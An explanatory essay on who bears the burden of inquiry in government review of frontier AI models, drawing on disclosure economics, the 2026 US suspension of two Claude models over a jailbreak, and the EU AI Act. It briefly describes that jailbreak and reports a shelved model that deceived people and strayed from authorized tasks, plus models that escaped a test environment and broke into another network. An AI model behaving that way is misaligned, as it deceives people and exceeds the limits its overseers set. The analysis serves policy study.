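# Who must investigate: the burden of inquiry in government review of AI models before release

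## Who must ask, who must answer and who pays

In a pre-deployment review, a government, or someone acting for one, examines an AI model before the developer (the company that trained it) releases it to the public or starts using it internally. These reviews mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. Reviewers look for dangers that would be hard to reverse after release, such as real help with making a biological weapon or an ability to break into the computers that run a power grid. Governments have long reviewed medicines, industrial chemicals, nuclear reactors and aircraft before letting anyone sell or run them.

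In any such review, somebody has to think of the danger, somebody has to test whether it is real, and somebody has to pay for the work. Arguments about how to divide these tasks are usually about whether the developer or the state should bear "the burden of proof". That phrase combines at least four separate questions, and a law can answer each of them differently.

### Four questions in one phrase

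Suppose a regulator reviewing a new model has a vague worry about chemical weapons. If the law gives the regulator the duty to raise a specific concern, the regulator must say exactly what it fears, and why, before the developer has to respond. The law could instead put that duty on the developer by requiring a filing that covers every serious danger the developer can think of.

Suppose someone has raised the concern that the model may be able to guide an amateur through the synthesis of a nerve agent. Somebody must then supply evidence, perhaps by having volunteers attempt harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model's help. Lawyers call this duty the burden of production, and a party that has this burden and produces no evidence loses on that question. If the burden is the developer's, the regulator can trigger it with an information request, which is a formal demand for documents,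 data, tests or access to the model.

The evidence is then inconclusive. The volunteers did somewhat better with the model, but the trial was small, and two of the chemists who graded it disagree about whether the difference matters. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the decision-maker is still in doubt after hearing all the evidence. It matters only in close cases, but many cases involving AI models may be close.

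The remaining question, which is easy to overlook, is what happens to the model if the regulator does nothing before the deadline. This default can matter more than everything else. Two statutes might both oblige developers to file a full set of test results, but one lets the developer release after 30 days unless the regulator objects, while the other makes the developer wait for written approval. If the agencies enforcing them have far too few examiners, developers under the first statute will release nearly every model with its test results unread, and developers under the second will release almost none. Both legislatures could truthfully claim to have put the burden on developers, which is one reason the debate over whether developers should have to show safety so often makes no progress.

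Who pays is a separate choice. A state can order a test and require the developer to pay for it, or it can employ its own testers and recover the cost through user fees on the companies under review, like those American drug makers pay.

In patent examination, the burden moves between the examiner and the applicant. An inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. Under the US patent office's examination manual, reproduced in Wiki Law School's *MPEP 2142*, the examiner must first support a finding of obviousness with facts. Lawyers call the result a prima facie case, one strong enough to stand unless somebody answers it. If the examiner fails to make that case, the applicant need not submit evidence on the point. If the examiner succeeds, the applicant must respond with evidence or argument. The examiner then weighs the two sides together,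 according to a 2016 federal appeals court decision quoted by BlueIron IP, a patent firm. The burden of production therefore shifts to the applicant, but the burden of persuasion need not shift with it. According to one opinion in *In Re Hans Oetiker*, an appeal over a rejected application, the examiner bears the burden of persuasion on obviousness and for that reason must produce the first evidence. *The Prima Facie Case of Obviousness*, a chapter of a legal treatise, says the examiner must reconsider all the evidence after the applicant replies, rather than treat the reply as a mere attempt to rebut a conclusion already reached.

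The patent arrangement works partly because earlier patents and papers are public, so the examiner can look up most of what an objection needs. Before an AI model is released, most of the equivalent information is private. The developer has the model, its training records, the results of every internal test and many of the people who know how to interpret them. It can test a half-finished version months before any outsider learns that the model exists. An official who must state a reasoned objection first, without access to any of this, may have nothing to state. But the developer also makes money from release and loses money from a bad test result, so although it can investigate most easily, it has the strongest reason not to find anything.

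### A worked example

Some invented figures, in millions of dollars, show how much this can matter. A model has a 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw. Releasing the model is worth 20, but a flaw would cause 1,000 in damage. The developer can run a test that costs 2 and catches 80% of flaws. The regulator has to build its test from outside, so it costs 10 and catches only 50%. Neither test raises false alarms.

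Releasing the model without any test has an expected value of 20 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −30. Holding it back is worth 0. If the developer tests, it finds a flaw 4% of the time (80% of 5%), and the model is held back. The model is released the other 96% of the time, including the 1% of all cases in which the test misses a flaw. The expected value is therefore 0.96 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 − 2 = +7.2. The same calculation for the regulator's test gives 0.975 × 20 − 0.025 × 1,000 − 10 = −15.5.

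| Policy | Flaw probability 5% | Flaw probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the model back | 0 | 0 |
| Release without a test | −30 | 19 |
| Release after a clean regulator's test | −15.5 | about 9.5 |
| Release after a clean developer's test | +7.2 | about 17.8 |

The regulator's test is even worse value than the table suggests. Release is worthwhile only when the chance of a flaw is below 20 in 1,000, or 2%. A clean result from the regulator's test lowers the chance from 5% to about 2.6%, so a sensible regulator would still hold the model, having spent 10 on a test that could not change its decision. A clean result from the developer's test lowers the chance to about 1%, which is low enough to justify release.

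The 2% line also affects the burden of persuasion. When the possible damage is fifty times the benefit, a regulator who is 95% sure that the model is sound should still refuse it. The required confidence follows from that ratio, so the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not" is a poor guide here.

With a flaw probability of 0.1%, the ranking changes. Releasing the model untested is worth 19, and having the developer test it first lowers that value to about 17.8, because the test costs more than the damage it can be expected to prevent. The developer's test is the best policy when the flaw probability is between roughly 0.26% and 8.3%. Below that range, it is better to release the model without testing, and above it, to withhold the model without testing.

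If a rule demands every conceivable test on every model, most of the money will go to tests in the 0.1% column. A duty to raise a specific concern can help find the cases that belong in the 5% column, because it calls for a reasoned objection, such as "this model was trained on these data, and an earlier one with similar training did this". The duty only helps if whoever has it also has the relevant information.

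The example leaves out false alarms in testing, the drawbacks of delay, and the fact that a company can sometimes repair a flaw or withdraw a model after release. Nobody knows the true value of the figure it sets at 5%. The largest omission is the developer's own conduct, since the +7.2 depends on the developer testing competently and reporting honestly.

If the developer's test catches fewer than about 65% of flaws, releasing a model because it passed is worse than holding it back. A developer can end up with a test that weak without faking anything, by picking easy questions. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which one player selected a sample and another decided whether to approve. The player in the researcher's role, who selected the sample, always gained from being able to manipulate the selection.

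Suppose the test works as well as claimed, but the developer hides some of the flaws it finds and releases the model anyway. If it hides more than about 18% of them, holding the model back would have been better. The developer has reason to hide flaws if it keeps the whole gain of 20 and expects to pay only a small fraction of any damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. If that fraction is under 7%, it does better to release without testing than to test and abide by the result. If the fraction is under 2%, it profits from releasing a model it knows to be flawed.

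### Reading silence as bad news

A regulator might be able to assume the worst about a developer that shows it nothing, as buyers can with sellers in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981). The paper uses the example of a box that holds anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many and may be vague but may not lie. A seller with three apples can label the box "at least three", so a buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty. A buyer who sees "at least six" should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Every seller, even a monopolist, ends up disclosing the truth because vagueness gains them nothing.

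Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for what it calls games of persuasion, and gives a regulated firm facing a regulator as an example. If good and bad sellers give the same vague report, the buyer pays a price somewhere between what the two are worth. The good seller would do better by disclosing its quality, so it does. The best of the remaining sellers then has the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst.

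A government could do without a disclosure law for AI, and rely on a law against lying and a suspicious official, only if this argument's assumptions held. The argument assumes that the seller already knows the quality and cannot lie, that checking and communication cost nothing, and that buyers reason correctly about motives. In Milgrom's version, the buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

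The first assumption to fail is that the seller knows the quality, because a developer may not know whether its model has a flaw. In the earlier example, the model had a 5% chance of a flaw. If developers who test report clean results and keep quiet about flaws, what the regulator can infer from silence depends on how many of them test. If every developer tests, a silent developer's model certainly has a flaw. If half of them test, the probability is only about 8.7%, since most silent developers never looked. If one in ten tests, it is 5.4%, barely above the original 5%. The regulator has good reason to suspect silence only where testing is nearly universal or where it can find out who has tested.

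Milgrom also considers a seller who has N pieces of data and a buyer who, like a busy regulator, can take in only k of them. In one equilibrium, the seller always presents the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. The buyer is not deceived, but learns less than the seller knows. To correct for the seller's selection, however, the buyer must know N. Ten clean results look the same whether the developer ran ten tests or picked the best ten from four hundred, so a reviewer has good reason to demand a list of all the tests that the developer ran, or better, a list that the developer files before running them.

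### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

The obvious fix is to require disclosure, but people who must reveal whatever they find may not look as hard.

The economics is more divided than that worry suggests. Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) compares compulsory with voluntary disclosure when gathering information costs money. In this analysis, people gather more information when they are free to keep quiet, but they gather more than is good for society. Shavell concludes that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers, and that only buyers may need the right to stay silent, as when a mining company surveys a field before making the farmer an offer. A developer seeking release is in the seller's position, so on its face the result favours disclosure duties.

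The case against mandatory disclosure comes from later work on dangerous products. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, start with firms that do not know how harmful their product is and can pay to find out. The harm is h, and π(h) is the firm's profit when customers know h. Under a disclosure duty, testing is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]) to the firm, which is the average profit when customers know the harm minus the profit when they assume average harm. That quantity is positive, so some firms still test. With voluntary disclosure, a firm that gets bad news can stay silent, and customers do not assume the worst because the firm may never have tested. This limits what a firm can lose from a bad result, so more firms test. Either rule can be better overall, because voluntary disclosure leads firms to learn more about their products but compulsory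 disclosure makes better use of what they know.

This applies only under two conditions. The first is that the state does not control testing itself. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could regulate information gathering perfectly, it should require disclosure as well. They doubt that it can, and they give examples of partial rules, such as the one that makes American manufacturers test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Testing rules for AI would likewise cover the dangers on the regulator's list but miss those that nobody has listed yet.

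The other condition concerns liability. Under strict liability, where the firm pays for all harm whether or not it was careless, Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules have the same effect, because customers who will be fully compensated don't need the information. Grossman finds something similar for warranties. When a seller cannot prove quality but both sides can see whether the product breaks, the seller offers a full warranty, and buyers take anything less as a bad sign. In the worked example, a developer that had to cover the whole 1,000 would choose to test and would act on the result, even without a regulator. This assumes that the developer has the 1,000. A catastrophe could bankrupt the company long before it had paid, and many of the victims would never have been its customers.

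Shavell's favourable result for sellers assumes that neither side knows more than the other before anyone investigates. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) drops this assumption. Its seller has lived in a house for ten years and suspects that there is water under the foundations. If the seller would have to show the buyer a bad survey, he may decide not to commission one, because the buyer cannot then tell his house from a better one that was also never surveyed. Yet owners with such suspicions are the ones who ought to investigate, since they could fix the damage. In the paper's basic model a disclosure duty is still the better rule, and voluntary disclosure can do better only when complications such as differing survey costs are added. Still, a developer whose engineers have a bad feeling about a model is in a position worryingly close to that seller's.

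Bar-Gill and Porat also point out that if a buyer may ask "did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law requires a truthful answer, voluntary disclosure becomes compulsory. A regulator that can require an answer to that question in an information request effectively has a disclosure law, which discourages testing to whatever extent such laws do.

These analyses all concern sales, where bad news lowers the price. In a government review, bad news may block release entirely, and then whether a disclosure duty discourages testing depends largely on the default outcome. In the worked example, suppose the developer keeps the 20 and expects to pay for none of the damage. If release is the default and the developer must disclose any results it has, it earns 20 without testing and 17.2 with testing, so it does not test. If the same disclosure duty applies but the model cannot be released until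 the developer produces a clean test, the developer earns nothing without testing and still earns 17.2 with testing, so it tests.

### Applicants who pay to persuade

A default of "no release without evidence" gets the developer to test, then. It does not follow that the developer will test the right amount. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study this situation, with drug approval as their main application. An applicant pays for research bit by bit, the results are public, and an evaluator decides. The product is either good or bad. The applicant gains from approval in both cases, whereas the evaluator gains if the product is good and loses if it is bad. There is some level of confidence at which the evaluator is exactly indifferent between approving and rejecting. (On the figures in the worked example, that level would be 98%.)

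Henry and Ottaviani compare three distributions of power. In the one that gives the evaluator the least power, the applicant can apply only once, and the evaluator must approve or reject without asking for more research. The applicant researches only until the evidence makes the evaluator indifferent between approving and rejecting, because the applicant has no use for further information. The evaluator then approves a product with zero expected value to it.

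An evaluator that has the right to send the applicant back for more research will use it, because the applicant pays for the research. This raises the standard for approval. But the applicant also expects development to take longer and cost more, so it gives up sooner when early results disappoint. As a result, the evaluator approves fewer bad products, but applicants abandon more good ones during development.

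An evaluator that can commit to a standard in advance sets it somewhat lower than the one it would be tempted to insist on later, which keeps the applicant working after disappointing early results. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides prefer this to having the evaluator decide as it goes along. This is an argument for publishing the standard for AI models before testing begins, and for sticking to it.

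The more provocative theorem shows that the better arrangement depends on the cost of research and on impatience. If research is free and nobody minds waiting, an evaluator that commits to a standard makes no mistakes, while an applicant that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request gets too many bad products approved. If research is expensive enough, or people are impatient enough, society does better with the *weak* evaluator, the one that faces the take-it-or-leave-it request. Whenever research is costly, the applicant abandons good products too early, and a demanding evaluator makes this worse because it ignores the applicant's costs and gains.

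The theorem matters to an AI regulator when the cost of research would make applicants abandon good products. A developer that can spend 2 on testing to earn 20 will not do that, so with figures like those a strong evaluator looks right. Delay is the better argument against a strong evaluator. If a model loses much of its value in a few months, a slow and exacting review is costly even when the tests are cheap. The dispute therefore depends on measurable quantities that the theorem does not supply.

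The model's assumptions also matter. The applicant and evaluator begin with the same belief about the product, so the applicant's engineers have no private doubts. Approval is final. The applicant suffers no harm when a bad product is approved, although Henry and Ottaviani note that they could add liability. The most important assumption is that the applicant reports truthfully. Henry and Ottaviani show that the results need not be public, as long as the applicant can prove what it discloses and the evaluator can see how long the research lasted. As with Milgrom's N, the evaluator needs to know how much investigation took place.

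Grossman and Milgrom also assume that sellers cannot lie, so none of this work explains how to keep a developer honest. As a rough illustration, suppose the developer has found the flaw, expects to pay for none of the damage and stands to gain 20 by keeping quiet. If the regulator uncovers one concealment in ten, the fine has to exceed 200 for disclosure to be more profitable. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, points out that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability by disclosing everything it learns or by never acquiring the information. A developer that deliberately avoids looking for flaws therefore escapes a fine for concealment, unless the law also requires it to look or keeps the model off the market until it has.

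## Voluntary review in the United States and the June 2026 suspension of two Claude models

No U.S. federal statute requires a developer to show a new model to the government before release. Review depends on voluntary agreements with companies, an executive order inviting them to cooperate, and older powers that Congress created for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and two models that had been out for three days went offline worldwide.

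### The testing agreements

The government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI in May 2026.

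The agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may hand over versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This access matters because a tester who sees only the public version can measure how often the model refuses to write an attack, but not how good the attack would be if someone got past the refusal.

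CAISI has no power to stop a release. If it finds nothing, or never reviews the model, the developer goes ahead with the release. The 2024 agreements also left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Little is public about how much testing the government does. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, one of the two suspended models, in the weeks before its launch. That figure combines work by the US and British governments, private firms and Anthropic's own staff, so the US government's share could be large or tiny. Anthropic has since promised to give the government evaluators reviewing its models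 computing power and to assign technical staff to work beside them.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has no legal power to compel access either, and examines what developers choose to give it. Anthropic lists it among the testers of Fable 5's safeguards, and CEPA, a think tank, says the British and US governments both reviewed the model before release. The institute can tell a developer about a weakness but cannot hold up the launch. Fable 5 became unavailable in Britain in June because of a decision by the US government.

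### An order that rules out licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a review process. They were to develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, makes that designation after consulting other officials.

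A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The partners may get the model well before the public does.

The length of this period was a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some administration officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Both the draft and the final order exclude such an approval requirement, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Nothing in the section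 on frontier models may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models.

That clause only stops officials from deriving a licensing power from that section. It does not remove licensing powers that agencies have under other laws, which a later section expressly preserves. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

Under the order itself, the developer takes the first step, and if it does nothing, it may release its model. It may also release the model if it grants access and the government does not respond for 30 days. The order does not require the developer to provide any particular evidence or the government to give reasons. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relies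 on existing funds and leaves the resources for testing unclear.

The criteria look narrow because they concern only hacking. A model with alarming capabilities in virology but ordinary hacking ability would not qualify. Because the tests are classified, a developer cannot check its own model against the threshold unless the government shares the details. Henry and Ottaviani argue for committing to a standard before research begins, which is hard to do when the applicant may not be allowed to know the standard. MeriTalk reported in August that the White House had met that month's deadline for the framework but had not said publicly what was in it or when companies would start using it.

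### From release to suspension and back

Two Commerce Department letters, Anthropic's statements and one official's testimony to Congress document the main events of June. Most of what is public about the phone calls comes from unnamed people, usually speaking for one side.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, a week after the order and before its framework existed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to find security flaws in software before attackers do. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

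The two sides disagree about what the government had accepted beforehand. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to deploy Fable 5, while officials say it failed to "honor" the new order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Sources in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* say the government had made clear that this release would be the order's first test case.

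The trouble reportedly began on Thursday 11 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

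Officials say they spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a company source says Anthropic received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further detail. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

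Events are better documented from 5:21 that afternoon, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg story carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says that Amodei called Lutnick that night to point out that the letter would take the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

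Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. On Thursday 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick. They asked about the factual basis for the decision, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

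Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but left Fable 5 restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### Evidence for a question nobody had written down

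The letter named no specific danger. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company found a report it believed was the basis for the directive and worked backwards from it.

According to Amazon's report, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic replied by comparing Fable 5 with weaker models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

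Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large financial stake in the result. But the tests are easy to repeat, and other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness. If the question was whether the jailbreak gave attackers something new, Anthropic had a good case that it did not.

The administration seems to have had a different concern, that the underlying model was dangerous and only its safeguards separated it from the public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable, and an official told Axios that no other model met the bar Mythos had set. On this view, even a narrow jailbreak is alarming, whatever it was first used to do. Showing that a weaker model can produce the same result does not address that concern, but evidence about how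 much further the jailbreak could be extended would. Anthropic also had some of that evidence, since no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. But a failure to find one is weaker evidence than a successful comparison, and Anthropic itself expected that somebody would eventually succeed.

The letter also reversed the default outcome. Anthropic had been able to sell the models unless somebody objected, but now it had to satisfy the government first, with no published standard and no deadline for the government's decision. Anthropic now bore the burden of persuasion and the cost of any delay.

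A new classifier ended the suspension. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI and the NSA had judged earlier changes insufficient, a US official told Axios, and agency heads approved the release one by one. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they did think that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to stay offline for eighteen days. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

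### The power behind the letter

Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a set of countries that includes Russia and China. The letter, however, covered foreigners of every nationality. Under a separate rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so the letter also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in America.

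It is doubtful that someone who types a question to a model on an American server has received an export. The user gets an answer but not the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The essay calls the directive's legal backing novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the framework plausible on its face, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

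Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter rested on an evaluation of the model's risks, not on a phone call. When pressed on whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval, and no interagency review took place. The bureau can act quickly through such letters because it skips the stage at which another department might have asked to see the evidence.

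### OpenAI's models and the senators' questions

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. Axios reported that the model was still on hold in early July, while OpenAI held daily technical talks with officials. The company had already complained that such reviews were unsustainable. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary pathway. Developers will probably treat the pathway as compulsory after hearing this from the head of the export-control bureau.

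In a letter dated 3 August and published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration for the criteria for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so, and the agencies and officials responsible. They also asked how a company can rebut a finding, and how officials will tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable vulnerability or an unacceptable capability. They asked, too, about changes that officials request informally while a company faces a possible penalty. The senators wanted answers within 30 days and said that a proper process needs a statute. One of them, Adam Schiff, has since proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would make a single procedure the only lawful way to suspend a model.

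In September OpenAI itself shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The order's classified tests measure hacking skill, so they might well have missed these problems.

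A developer that cared only about profit and expected to pay for none of the damage would have released the model anyway. OpenAI did not, so it must have expected release to hurt the company in some way, or cared about more than profit. That is encouraging, but when a company announces that it has shelved a model, outsiders still do not know which other models it released despite doubts.

### The White House Accord

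On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". They promised to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of each company's board receives the reports and must ensure that the company fixes any problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

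CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Each company therefore picks and pays its own auditor. An auditor inside the company could in principle see every test the developer ran, including the embarrassing ones, which an outside reviewer cannot. But an auditor that hopes to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient, and its reports go to the client's board.

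The accord adds no regulatory requirements and sets no legal penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), described the approach as "self-policing". A signatory that has no auditor on 1 January can keep releasing models, though its reputation would suffer somewhat.

### Is voluntary review good enough?

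Voluntary review can be set up and changed quickly. The order gave agencies 60 days to produce a framework, and officials can revise a classified test without a public rulemaking when models improve. Secrecy is useful because a published list of the attacks that worry the NSA would also help attackers. Companies may also share more with a tester who cannot block their product. A developer that hands over a version of its model without safeguards is trusting the tester with the most damaging evidence it has, and under a licensing law its lawyers might advise it to hand over only what the law requires.

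The June suspension weakened this last argument. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, and the model went offline about a day after a business partner reported a flaw. A cloud company that finds a jailbreak now has to consider that telling an official could take down a product it sells, and developers may become more selective about whom they let test their models. This is the familiar problem of disclosure discouraging investigation, except that here the penalty followed from someone else's research. The administration would answer that it penalized Anthropic for responding slowly, not for the flaw. If so, developers should learn to respond faster, and testing need not suffer. Which account is right depends largely on what was said in phone calls that the public knows about only from the participants.

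Critics mainly complain that the government turned to coercion anyway, without the safeguards a coercive law would have contained. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable" instrument available. One person told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic said in its statement on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

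Voluntary review under the order also starts too late for some dangers, because the access period is tied to when a developer plans to share a model with outsiders. According to the senators' letter, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during an internal evaluation in July and broke into another company's network, although nobody had instructed them to.

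## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union already has a statute of the kind the American senators asked for. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to look for serious dangers, reduce them and report what they did. One regulator can demand the evidence, test a model itself and order it off the market. But a developer that has done its own assessment does not need approval before release. It can put a model on sale the day it files its report, before any official has read the report.

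The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act's strictest rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation among the risks.

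### A presumption the developer can rebut

A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to measure, *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such capabilities. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days.

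*Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission can learn about a model before training has finished. American officials have no right to such notice, so they may be unable to ask about a model because they don't know it exists.

With its notification, the developer may submit arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), these arguments must be based on what the model can do, so pointing to good safeguards would presumably not help. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are "not sufficiently substantiated" and the developer has failed to show that the model poses no systemic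 risk. The developer therefore has both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to reply, and the presumption of systemic risk probably stands until it replies.

The Commission must justify designating a model below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific advisers. The criteria, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. A developer that disagrees must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then give new reasons.

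Counting operations is a crude way to find dangerous models, but the burden of a false alarm is fairly small. A harmless model that crosses the threshold can still go on sale after some testing and paperwork. The threshold would be much harder to defend if crossing it meant waiting for a licence.

### The report that arrives with the model

Article 55 of the Act requires developers in this class to evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. The article covers these duties in less than a page, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

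Signing the Code is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign still has the duties in the Act, and must find another way to show the Commission that it meets them. It can also expect more information requests than signatories, which get what the Commission calls increased trust.

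Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a signatory first writes a framework that sets out how it will assess risks and how much risk it will accept. Before releasing a model, the signatory writes a Model Report. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what the safety margin is, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate the justification. This is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

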